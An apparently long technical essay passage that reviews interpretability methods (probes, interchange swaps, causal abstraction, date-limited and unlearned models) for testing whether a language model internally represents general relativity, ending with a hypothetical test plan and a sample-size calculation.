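The +0.97 is weaker evidence about training objectives than it appears, because the swap almost guarantees that the readout will respond. Suppose the probe estimates the energy as w·h + b, so that u points along w. After the swap, w·h_new equals w·h_donor exactly, so a readout identical to the probe would always output the probe's estimate of the donor's energy. Any accurate readout that relied mostly on u would do nearly the same, so the +0.97 adds little to the R² of 1.00. It does not show that the pendulum network would have used energy if its training had rewarded doing so, because that network never changed. Training separate networks for the two tasks would test this directly.

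The correlation of −0.01 does not clearly show that the network ignores energy either. At a given angle, a pendulum with more energy moves faster, but it may be swinging left or right. If the network used the donor's energy, its predicted velocity would rise in one case and fall in the other, and the two changes would cancel in the correlation. Liao and Cao themselves say that the correlation should vanish when a quantity has no linear relation to the output. A better check would be to calculate the energy of the predicted state and compare it with the donor's.

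Another problem is that a network can hold several copies of the same quantity. Liao and Cao note that swapping one direction leaves other copies of the energy in place, so their positive results are lower bounds. Their null results may also understate the effect for this reason, though they found no effect in the pendulum network even when they swapped up to 16 dimensions at once. In a test with readouts trained on energy, the correlation fell from +0.70 in a network with 16 activations per layer to +0.19 in one with 64, while R² stayed at 0.98. A language model has thousands of activations per layer, so swapping a single direction could easily miss a quantity the model uses.

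Some of the numbers also need care:

- A more conservative estimate in the appendix gives the pendulum readout a correlation of +0.17 instead of +0.97.
- In a simulated wave, a probe recovered energy from the prediction network with an R² of only 0.13. The 0.99 in the main results comes from a different network trained on energy, so the wave is not an example of a readable but unused quantity.
- The twelve models form two tight groups, so the correlation of +0.97 with accuracy amounts to little more than one comparison between two groups.
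- For one system, the paper gives a correlation of −1.02, which is impossible. Elsewhere it gives −0.69 for the same system.

The general warning still holds despite these problems. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a study in which a linear probe could recover the moral framing of a question from a pretrained model, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. For γ, the researcher should measure the model's own answer after a swap rather than train a new readout to respond to the swap.

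The effect of a swap also depends on the layer. In Poseidon-B, swapping a simple sum of the flow's velocities had almost no effect in the middle of the network, but the correlation rose to +0.36 near the output. The output includes those velocities, so a swap just before it changes them directly. Similarly, swapping γ in a language model's last layers could overwrite a nearly finished answer without affecting any calculation about gravity.

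### Which method a network uses for a spring

A quantity that matters to the answer could still belong to several different calculations. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried to identify the calculation itself. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring and compared three textbook methods for calculating the next position and velocity:

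- **Linear multistep** combines the positions, velocities and rates of change from several past moments.
- **Taylor expansion** starts from the latest moment and adds a series of smaller and smaller corrections.
- **The matrix exponential** multiplies the latest position and velocity by a two-by-two table of numbers that gives the next ones exactly.

Each method needs an intermediate quantity that appears in neither the input nor the output. Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for concluding that a network uses a method. A probe should recover the quantity, networks that encode it better should predict more accurately, the quantity should account for almost all the variation in some layer's activations, and changing the quantity should change the output as the method predicts.

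| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the activations encode the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of a layer's variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks in which the intervention beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last criterion, the researchers rebuilt a layer's activations from the quantity alone and put them back into the network. When that quantity was the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted the motion better than always guessing the average would. The researchers also rebuilt the activations for a different interval between moments and checked whether the predictions changed to match. The matrix exponential again worked best.

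The other two methods also scored well above zero, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the networks did not use them. They tested this with artificial activations that contained only the matrix exponential's quantity. The other two methods had about the same scores for encoding and explained variation on these activations as on the real networks, so their original scores could be a by-product of that quantity. A researcher studying gravity could likewise build artificial activations from separate memorised formulas and measure how well a probe for γ does on them.

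The evidence for the matrix exponential is good for the frictionless spring, but it does not show whether the networks found the exact solution or use the matrix exponential as a numerical method. Both would give the same result in this test, because the entries of the two-by-two table are the same sines and cosines that appear in the textbook solution.

The method also worked less well in other settings. When the researchers added friction, the share of variation explained by the matrix exponential fell from 0.78 to 0.16, and they report no successful intervention. In a simpler task, multiplying by an unknown number, interventions succeeded fully in 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5 more.

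The criterion about explained variation does not suit language models. A layer processing a problem about starlight also has to encode grammar, vocabulary and the names of stars, so γ would account for only a tiny part of the variation in the layer's activations even if the model relied on γ.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this idea from one quantity to a whole calculation. The researcher writes a small algorithm and pairs each of its variables with part of the network's activations. If the network implements the algorithm, replacing those activations with ones from another input should have the same effect as making the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

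For γ, the algorithm could have one variable that feeds the formulas for light, radar and orbits. Setting that variable to 0.5 in the algorithm changes the deflection of a grazing ray to 1.31 arcseconds, and swapping the paired activations should make the network output 1.31 too. Unlike a probe's score, this accuracy depends on what the network does with the activations.

Distributed alignment search, a common technique for finding the right activations, rotates the activations into new coordinates. It trains the rotation until swapping a few of these coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

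They proved that, under a few assumptions, some map will match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that every layer could produce any output if its activations were right. Roughly, the map can then identify the inputs and set activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The match therefore depends on computation done by the map, as in the philosophers' objection that almost anything can implement a computation.

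Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model is given text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm matched untrained networks in 100% of swaps. It also matched small trained models that could not do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, however, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

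Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn it from limited data. One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map they tried, probably because their nonlinear map was too small. In practice, a flexible map can fail to find a match, but finding one is only weak evidence that the model uses the theory.

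Restricting the map to linear functions solves this problem only if the network encodes its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. A test for general relativity has an advantage because the researcher can fit the map on problems about light and test it on problems about radar and orbits, as with a probe.

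### When a swap creates its own effect

Even a linear swap can change the output through a pathway that the network never uses. Suppose a network has two activations. The first always equals γ, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second would change the answer about light if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every real prompt. The network therefore does not use γ.

Suppose a search for an effective direction returns u = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. The base has activations (1, 0), and the donor, with γ = 0.5, has (0.5, 0). The interchange formula gives (0.75, −0.25). The second activation is no longer 0, so the answer changes. This change follows the difference in γ, so the network seems to use γ. But replacing both activations with the donor's would give (0.5, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

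*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports this illusion in a language model doing the task with two names. Swapping along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the layer's entire activations increased that preference by 8%. The illusion also appeared with 100 dimensions instead of one.

Checking that the edit is small does not help. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a swap along one direction never moves the activations farther than the full difference between base and donor. In the example, the edit has length 0.35, and the two inputs are 0.5 apart.

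*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that such effects can still be meaningful. A layer might carry two quantities that push the answer in opposite directions. Swapping the whole layer changes both, so their effects can cancel, while swapping along one direction isolates a real effect. A larger effect from swapping part of a layer than from swapping all of it is therefore a warning sign, but not proof of an illusion.

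To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can split the direction into a part that affects the later layers and a part that doesn't, and swap each separately. If the part that affects them hardly varies with γ on ordinary prompts, the swap has probably activated a normally dormant pathway. The researcher can also choose donors that match the base in everything except γ. Swapping the full activation then changes little besides γ, and it should shift the answer the same way and by a similar amount as swapping only the direction.

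### One edit, several predictions

The table of claims about γ set out earlier asks whether several predictions share one internal state. With interchange, a researcher can test this directly:

1. Write problems about unfamiliar stars and planets, with β fixed at 1 and clues that imply different values of γ.
2. Find a linear direction for γ using only problems about light.
3. Swap the value along that direction in new problems about light, radar delay and the advance of a planet's orbit, and in questions whose answers do not depend on γ.
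4. Repeat everything with random directions and with an untrained network.

The model should answer without written steps, because it could otherwise work out γ again from the prompt. The clues to γ also remain available to later layers, so making the swap at every token from the first clue onwards is safer. To avoid trouble with long numbers, the researcher can calculate several possible answers in advance and measure the probability the model gives each one.

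Under the post-Newtonian formulas, a swap that moves γ away from 1 should change the bending of light and the radar delay by the same percentage, and the planet's extra advance by four thirds of that percentage. Swaps of different sizes should all give the same ratio, so the researcher does not need to know exactly how far a swap moved γ.

Suppose that a swap increases the predicted bending of light by 15%. The other answers then depend on what the swap changed:

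| What the swap changed | Radar delay | Advance per century | Length of the planet's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state for γ | +15% | +20% | No change |
| A state that scales every relativistic correction | +15% | +15% | No change |
| A mechanism used only for light | No change | No change | No change |
| A state for the star's mass | +15% | +23% | −7% |

The last row shows why the test needs questions about unrelated physics. A heavier star bends light more, and it also makes the planet complete more orbits per century, so the total advance grows faster than the bending does. With noisy answers, 23% would be hard to tell from 20%, but the planet's shorter year would reveal the heavier star. The researcher should also ask about topics unrelated to gravity, such as the boiling point of water, to check that the swap hasn't disrupted the model more broadly.

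Two results together would be positive evidence for separate mechanisms: the direction found from light changes answers about light but not orbits, and a direction found from orbits does the reverse, each by the right amount. The researcher should run both searches before concluding that the mechanisms are separate, because if the direction found from light fails on orbits and the search on orbits finds nothing, the model may be using γ in a form that linear methods cannot reach.

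A network might also fall between these cases, using the same γ for light and radar, whose formulas contain the same factor, but handling orbits separately. The swap would then raise the light and radar predictions by 15% and leave the orbit prediction unchanged. Such a network would connect more than a list of formulas does, but it would lack the link between light and planets that makes the γ example a good test of the theory.

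A network that put one value of γ into three memorised formulas would still pass, so the researcher also has to edit the rate at which the curvature of space weakens with distance. This curvature could fall as 1/r² in the donor problem and as 1/r in the base problem. Using only problems about light, the researcher would look for a direction in the activations that, when swapped, changes the answer from the one given by the 1/r law to the one given by the 1/r² law. They would then apply the same swap to problems about radar.

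In general relativity, half of the radar delay comes from the time part of the metric and half from the space part. Both halves grow slowly as the reflecting planet gets farther from the Sun. If the curvature of space fell as 1/r², the space half would level off once the signal was well clear of the Sun, so the total delay would grow only about half as fast with the planet's distance. The standard formula for the delay has no setting that produces this change. If the swap changed the network's answers about light but its predicted radar delay kept growing at the usual rate, that would be evidence against a shared description of curved space, even if the network had passed every test with γ.

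## Training models on text that lacks the theory

The tests described so far all use a model trained on text about general relativity, so almost any success could come from memorized formulas. Researchers can rule this out with a date-limited model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen year. If that year is 1911 and the model writes down Einstein's field equations, it cannot be reciting them, because Einstein did not publish them until November 1915.

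For newer discoveries, the same guarantee is easier to get. In a 2025 essay, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training text. This can't work for a theory more than a century old. Disguising the theory, as Mishra and colleagues did with landmark discoveries, doesn't give that guarantee either, because the model may have read the original.

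### What a pass or a failure would mean

Testing a date-limited model shows whether it can discover the theory, but a model that fails might still be capable of representing it. Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations by 1913, but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. Einstein then spent two years on a different set of equations, which were wrong. He would have failed the 1911 test in 1914, even though he was clearly capable of representing the theory.

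A date-limited model's failure is therefore very weak evidence about ordinary models. Even if the model passes, a researcher would still have to intervene on its activations to find out whether it represents the theory internally.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis proposed the 1911 cut-off at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he meant it as a test for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He expects a system to pass within the next decade, according to El País's *El test de Einstein* (2026).

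His proposal gives a year and a target but few details. A fuller protocol, also called the Einstein Test, covers past breakthroughs in general:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough and assembles the knowledge available before it. The system may train on this material and nothing else.
3. The testing team describes the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without pointing to the clues that later turned out to matter.
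4. The system can ask for experimental results. Experts supply them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them.
5. The test ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The protocol has the committee, rather than the developers, choose the training text, which reduces the risk of leakage (later knowledge getting into that text). It does not explain how the committee would find every later insertion in millions of old documents, which its proposers acknowledge would be a significant challenge.

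Two of the steps would be especially difficult for general relativity. In the third step, even mentioning Mercury is a clue, because astronomers before Einstein mostly blamed the extra advance in its orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. In the fifth, the judges would have to decide what "equivalent" means. If the system produced the torsion version of the theory, some physicists would pass it, while others would say it had found a different theory with the same predictions.

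### What was already in print

The judges would also need to know the old literature well, because much of what sounds like general relativity was in print before 1911.

| What the model writes | Where it could have read it |
|---|---|
| Acceleration imitates gravity | Einstein's work on the equivalence principle, from 1907 |
| Matter is curved space | William Clifford's speculations in the 1870s |
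| Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century | Astronomers' measurements from the 1880s |
| The correct formula for that advance | An 1898 paper by Paul Gerber, whose derivation was unsound |
| The Sun bends starlight by about 0.88 arcseconds | Calculations that treated light as Newtonian particles |
| The Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds | Nowhere |
| Einstein's field equations | Nowhere |

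A model could combine the first five rows into an impressive essay on curved space without discovering anything. Predicting that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds is stronger evidence, but the model could get that value by doubling the Newtonian figure for a bad reason. The judges should require the field equations, or something equivalent, and check that the model can derive both the bending of light and the advance of Mercury's perihelion from them.

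### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a *Science and Technology Daily* article based on a feature in *Nature*, describes the attempt.

Hla described to the model phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. The model occasionally produced something interesting, and once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed,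 and tended to imitate the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

The remark about pulses is weaker evidence than it seems, because Newton thought that light consisted of particles and nineteenth-century books still discussed his view. Einstein's new idea in 1905 was that the energy of each packet of light depends only on the light's frequency. A reader who knows this can easily read it into the words "independent pulses". It would help to ask the model whether making the light twice as bright gives each electron more energy. On Einstein's account, brighter light releases more electrons but does not give each one more energy.

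The elevator prompt has the opposite problem, because it supplies much of the insight the model was supposed to find. A correct answer about gravity and acceleration could be little more than a paraphrase of the prompt.

Machina Mirabilis also has only 3.3 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens. Hla considers it too small for meaningful reasoning, so its failures are weak evidence about what a larger date-limited model could do.

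### A model that stops at 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a larger model, with 13 billion weights, in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions dated before 1931.

talkie-1930 cannot be used for the 1911 test because its training text continues for 15 years after Einstein completed general relativity. The text covers the 1919 eclipse, when measurements of the bending of starlight made him famous. Some reports have confused the two projects. AI Explorer's *A Thought‑Experiment Challenge* claims that Alec Radford is testing a model trained only on physics from before the 1911 cut-off. Radford and his co-authors only mention Hassabis's question as an example of what such models might help to answer.

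Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could learn the programming language Python, which did not exist in 1930. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a small share of the problems, far fewer than a model trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but it might also be a lucky edit, since the model had 100 attempts.

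To separate the effect of the old text from that of model size, talkie's developers built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on web text. The two did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

Such a pair would also help researchers study internal representations. Suppose a probe recovered γ equally well from a model trained on text up to 1906 and from a twin trained on text that included modern physics. The probe would then be relying on something that any language model computes from the prompt, because the first model was never trained on the theory. An untrained network, the usual control, is a less demanding comparison because it has not learned to process language or do arithmetic either.

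### How later facts get in

A date-limited model rules out recitation only if its training text predates the cutoff. Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their results show that this is not yet true. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of the laws he had signed. The larger version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

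Later facts can enter in several ways:

- A library catalogue gives the wrong date for a modern book.
- A modern edition of an old book contains a new introduction or footnotes.
- Software that turns scanned pages into text inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that newer systems based on AI models sometimes do this. Older software avoids the problem but makes so many errors that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on its output gets only 30% of the performance it would get from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.
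- A modern model helps with fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's replies during this stage, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in conversations that became training examples.

Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for phrases from after 1930. Even a very good filter may not be enough, because a single popular account of relativity would ruin the 1911 test. If only one token in a million came from later documents, talkie would still have been trained on 260,000 such tokens, about two or three books' worth.

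They also measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This gradual rise is hard to interpret. Events of the 1930s may be easier to predict because they resemble those of the 1920s, but leakage of text from the 1930s would also make them less surprising.

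A check for the theory itself would be more useful. The tester could compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the statements that the Sun bends starlight by 1.45, 1.75 and 1.95 arcseconds. A model trained on no text about general relativity should not favor 1.75. The tester could also ask about details that nobody could derive from physics, such as Arthur Eddington's observation of the 1919 eclipse from the island of Príncipe. If a supposedly pre-1911 model can supply that detail, its training text probably includes the theory as well.

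Stricter filtering and earlier cut-offs also leave less text, which makes the model weaker. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. It would not be surprising if a model at that level failed to discover general relativity, and the failure could be due to weak mathematical ability rather than an inability to form new theories.

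### Whether a language model could make the jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail the 1911 test for a deeper reason. He uses a classification of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Peirce:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Given the field equations and the mass of the Sun, a physicist can calculate Mercury's advance.
- **Induction** finds a rule from many cases. After dropping many objects, a physicist concludes that all of them fall with the same acceleration.
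- **Abduction** proposes an explanation for something puzzling. From the thought that a falling person feels no weight, Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent.

Zahavy thinks that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was too little data. Newton's theory matched almost every observation, and a hypothesized planet, Vulcan, seemed to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from axioms, and the axioms were missing. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

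The missing step, in his view, is a "jump" from experience to new axioms. Einstein made it by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel. Because a language model has only text, Zahavy concludes that it cannot make this jump and that AI systems will need simulated worlds where they can act and observe the results. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that language models can do one kind of abduction, choosing the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But he denies that they can invent a cause that has no precedent in language.

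It is hard to predict the result of the 1911 test from this argument, because text from 1911 already contains the step Zahavy considers hardest. Einstein had his idea about falling observers in 1907. The model would still have to decide that spacetime is curved, which Einstein did in 1912, and then find the equations. A cut-off of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim more directly.

The argument that there was no error to learn from can also be disputed. Newton's theory gives every body two masses, one that resists acceleration and one that responds to gravity, and does not explain why they are equal. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that they agree to about one part in a billion. A system that looked for the simplest account of its data would have had good reason to replace the two with one. Zahavy replies that the simplicity of general relativity became visible only after years of more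 complicated attempts, and that such a system might instead add a planet to explain its data. This is a fair point about how hard the search would be, but it doesn't show that induction is the wrong kind of reasoning for it. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the orbit experiments with Vafa, suggests in 张's article that AI systems should be judged on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on accuracy. A system trained that way could start looking for a better theory without a failed prediction.

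A stronger objection is that Zahavy describes how Einstein found the theory but does not show that this was the only way to find it. Richard Feynman and other physicists later derived Einstein's equations without the elevator thought experiment. They started with a gravitational field somewhat like the electromagnetic field and required that the field's own energy also produce gravity. They then derived the field equations by making the theory consistent. Zahavy himself classes the first step, proposing a field theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, as deduction. This route was much easier to see because Feynman knew what he was looking for, but none of its steps depends on bodily sensation.

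In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he says that, unlike Einstein's leap, it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he does not think current models can infer a general theory of the world from sparse data. The result makes it less likely that language models are generally unable to form new concepts, but it does not refute Zahavy, who limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences.

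Zahavy's argument is also compatible with a language model representing general relativity internally, because he accepts that a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's axioms once it had them.

### Removing the theory from a trained model

Training a new model on old text is expensive and produces a weak model. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes instead to use unlearning to remove a result from a capable modern model. The paper describes the method but reports no experiments.

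The researcher chooses a target result T and lists its "forget-closure", which includes every statement of T, paraphrases of it, the intermediate results that imply it and the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The researcher then changes the model's weights to remove everything on the list, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less probable. The model must then derive T again from a set of permitted axioms and tools. Yang suggests starting with a theorem or an algorithm, because software can check a proof or run a program. For example, the researcher could remove a well-known method for finding one string of letters inside another and test whether the model can reinvent it.

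The inference fails if the removal is incomplete, and many unlearning methods suppress an answer without erasing the information behind it. Suppose a model no longer answers "1.75 arcseconds" when asked how much the Sun bends starlight, but the number and the formula are still in its weights. If a prompt supplies the equivalence principle and some geometry, the model might retrieve the old answer and present it after several pages of apparent derivation, and the researcher would wrongly report a rediscovery.

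Yang therefore recommends auditing the model by asking for the result in other words and through indirect questions, looking for traces of it in the activations, and checking whether a little fine-tuning brings it back. Studies that Yang cites found that forgotten material often returns after small amounts of fine-tuning or prompting.

For general relativity, the last audit is ambiguous. If the researcher reteaches the model the bending of light and it can then also calculate the advance of Mercury's perihelion, it may have remembered the second result or derived it. Facts that cannot be derived from the theory, such as Eddington's observation of the 1919 eclipse from Príncipe, would help here too. If the model also recalls Príncipe, although the fine-tuning text never mentioned it, the unlearning had only hidden the old material.

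Removing too much causes the opposite error. General relativity uses the geometry of curved surfaces, which mathematicians also use for other purposes, and its equations resemble others in physics. A model that has lost this related material would lack the tools to derive the theory. Yang proposes to test the model on unrelated subjects afterwards, but a general exam could miss damage to one branch of geometry. The researcher should therefore test the permitted mathematics directly.

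The forget-closure of general relativity also has no clear boundary. In mathematics, the permitted axioms imply the theorem, so there is a derivation for the model to find. Yang suggests that in physics a model could derive a forgotten equation from fundamental laws, but Einstein's field equations are themselves the fundamental law. If the researcher leaves in the equivalence principle and the idea of curved spacetime, most of the theory remains, and removing them turns the task back into the 1911 test.

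Yang takes a failure to rediscover the theory as a sign that the model's knowledge "was never truly generative". This goes too far, because a physicist who lost all memory of general relativity would probably not rediscover it either. The procedure also destroys whatever representation the model had, so it can't be the main way to look for one.

Partial removal is more informative because, as Yang notes, models often reconstruct a forgotten fact through other chains of reasoning. If a researcher made a model forget only that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and audits showed that the number was gone, a correct answer would have to come from more general knowledge. That knowledge could still be the formula for the bending of light, so the researcher would have to remove the formula as well and test whether the model could derive the answer from what it has learned about the metric.

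### Teaching the theory but not its consequences

Researchers can also teach a theory to a date-limited model and test whether the model holds it. They need a consequence of the theory that nobody had worked out when the training text ended. For a model whose training text ends in 1930, the delay of radar signals is a good candidate. General relativity implies that a signal passing close to the edge of the Sun on its way to Mars and back takes about 250 millionths of a second longer than it otherwise would. Irwin Shapiro didn't propose measuring this delay until 1964, so a clean corpus from before 1931 is very unlikely to contain the answer.

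Radar did not exist yet, so the question would have to describe a wireless signal that bounces off a planet. A correct answer would show that the model could extend a theory it had read about to a new case, but not that it had started from the field equations, because books of the 1920s also described how light appears to slow down near the Sun, and the delay can be calculated from that in one more step.

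A failure by talkie would mean little, because a model that can write only one-line programs is unlikely to manage the calculation. A success would also be doubtful, because information from the 1950s leaked into its training data. A stronger model with the same cut-off and fewer leaks could make this a useful test. It would test representation much more directly than the 1911 test does, because the model would only have to use general relativity, not invent it.

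## A complete test plan for general relativity

The plan below illustrates how to combine the tests described so far into a single study of one model. Nobody has run it, and the results near the end are invented.

### The model and the claim

The plan uses Qwen3.5-27B, a language model from Alibaba whose 27 billion weights anyone can download. With the weights, a researcher can record and change the model's activations while it computes an answer. The plan requires this because the model's answers alone cannot establish that it internally represents general relativity.

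Stronger open models exist, but this one has published sparse autoencoders for all 64 of its layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained them on the version that follows instructions. The main test doesn't need them, but they could later help show which features make up a direction that worked.

Other open models have different advantages. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, as well as transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside a layer instead of describing its activations. The transcoders would suit a search for the laws that connect γ to the answers. *Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin) provides autoencoders for the newer Gemma 4, including one for layer 30 of the 31-billion-weight version. Researchers can trace *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, back to its training data, so they could check whether the data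 cont ​ains a suspicious number that the model may have recited.

The researcher should repeat the plan on a second model, such as Gemma 3 27B, whatever the first result, because one model is not enough for a general conclusion. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines calculations that models got wrong by a single plus or minus sign. In all five models tested fully, the sign was usually settled in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting one direction from the activations reversed 13 of 14 such errors in Llama-3.3-70B on a calculus task, but almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contributed to the sign.

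The claim under test is one sentence:

> When Qwen3.5-27B predicts the bending of light, the delay of radar signals and the advance of a planet's perihelion, it uses one internal variable for how strongly mass curves space.

The perihelion is the point of an orbit closest to the star. The variable is γ, and the claim from the earlier table is that several predictions share this quantity.

### The problems

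Each problem has to imply a value of γ without stating it or using any of the three phenomena as a clue. For example, suppose surveyors lay measuring rods end to end from a large circle around a star straight in to a smaller one. In flat space, the distance could be calculated from the circumferences of the two circles, but because the star curves space, the surveyors measure slightly more. The extra length is proportional to γ. Between the edge of the Sun and a circle ten times as large, it is about 3.4 kilometres.

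A problem about light could read:

> A ray of light passing a certain star turns by 60 units in our universe. In another universe, gravity differs only in how strongly mass curves space. Rods laid towards the same star show 30% less extra length there than here. By how many units does the ray turn there? Reply with one number.

Here γ is 0.7 and β stays at 1. If a ray turns by 60 units in general relativity, the post-Newtonian formulas now give 60 × (1 + 0.7)/2 = 51 units. A radar delay of 60 units also becomes 51, and a perihelion advance of 60 units becomes 60 × (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 48.

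The wording of the clue should vary. "25% more extra length there than here" means that γ is 1.25, while "25% more extra length here than there" means that it is 0.8. Because the same number and words go with different values of γ, a linear probe can't get γ just by combining them. The value in our universe ranges from 30 to 70 units and γ from 0.5 to 1.5, which keeps every correct answer to two digits and avoids most of the trouble models have with long numbers.

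The model must answer at once so that it cannot work out γ in writing. The researcher records the probability that the model assigns to each number from 10 to 99 as its reply, and takes the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, as the model's answer.

### What the rivals predict

The plan compares the claim with three rival hypotheses:

- **Recited values.** The model repeats familiar results and ignores the clue.
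- **One formula per phenomenon.** The model has a working formula for each phenomenon, and each formula has its own internal variable.
- **Newtonian gravity with corrections.** The model starts from Newton's answer and adds a relativistic correction, and one state sets the size of all the corrections. If it treats light as Newtonian particles, only half of the bending is a correction. If it assumes that Newton's gravity leaves light alone, all of the bending is. The radar delay and the extra perihelion advance are corrections in both versions.

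In the table, "points" are percentages of the value in our universe, and the answers in the first row are for the example with 60 units and 30% less extra length.

| Test | Shared variable for curvature | Recited values | One formula per phenomenon | Newtonian gravity with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for light, radar and perihelion | 51, 51, 48 | 60, 60, 60 | 51, 51, 48 | 51, 42, 42 or 42, 42, 42 |
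| Probe used on a phenomenon left out of its training | Recovers γ | Fails | Fails | Recovers the size of the correction, which rises with γ |
| Swap in a phenomenon that the probe was trained on | Answer moves | No change | Answer moves | Answer moves |
| Swap in the phenomenon left out | Answer moves | No change | No change | Answer moves |
| Change in radar and perihelion when a swap adds 30 points to light | 30 and 40 | Light does not move | No linked change | 60 and 60, or 30 and 30 |
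| Swap in questions that do not depend on γ | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A model that uses separate formulas gives the same answers as one that uses the shared variable, so only the tests on activations can distinguish them. Even most of those tests can't rule out the correction hypothesis, which requires comparing the sizes of the changes.

### How many pairs the swaps need

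Each swap uses a pair of problems, a base and a donor. If the model uses γ, a donor whose γ is much higher than the base's should raise the answer more than one whose γ is slightly higher. The test statistic is the correlation between the difference in γ and the change in the answer (in points).

The approximate number of pairs needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / arctanh(r))² + 3

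where z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With r = 0.3, arctanh(r) is 0.3095, so

n = (2.80 / 0.3095)² + 3 ≈ 85

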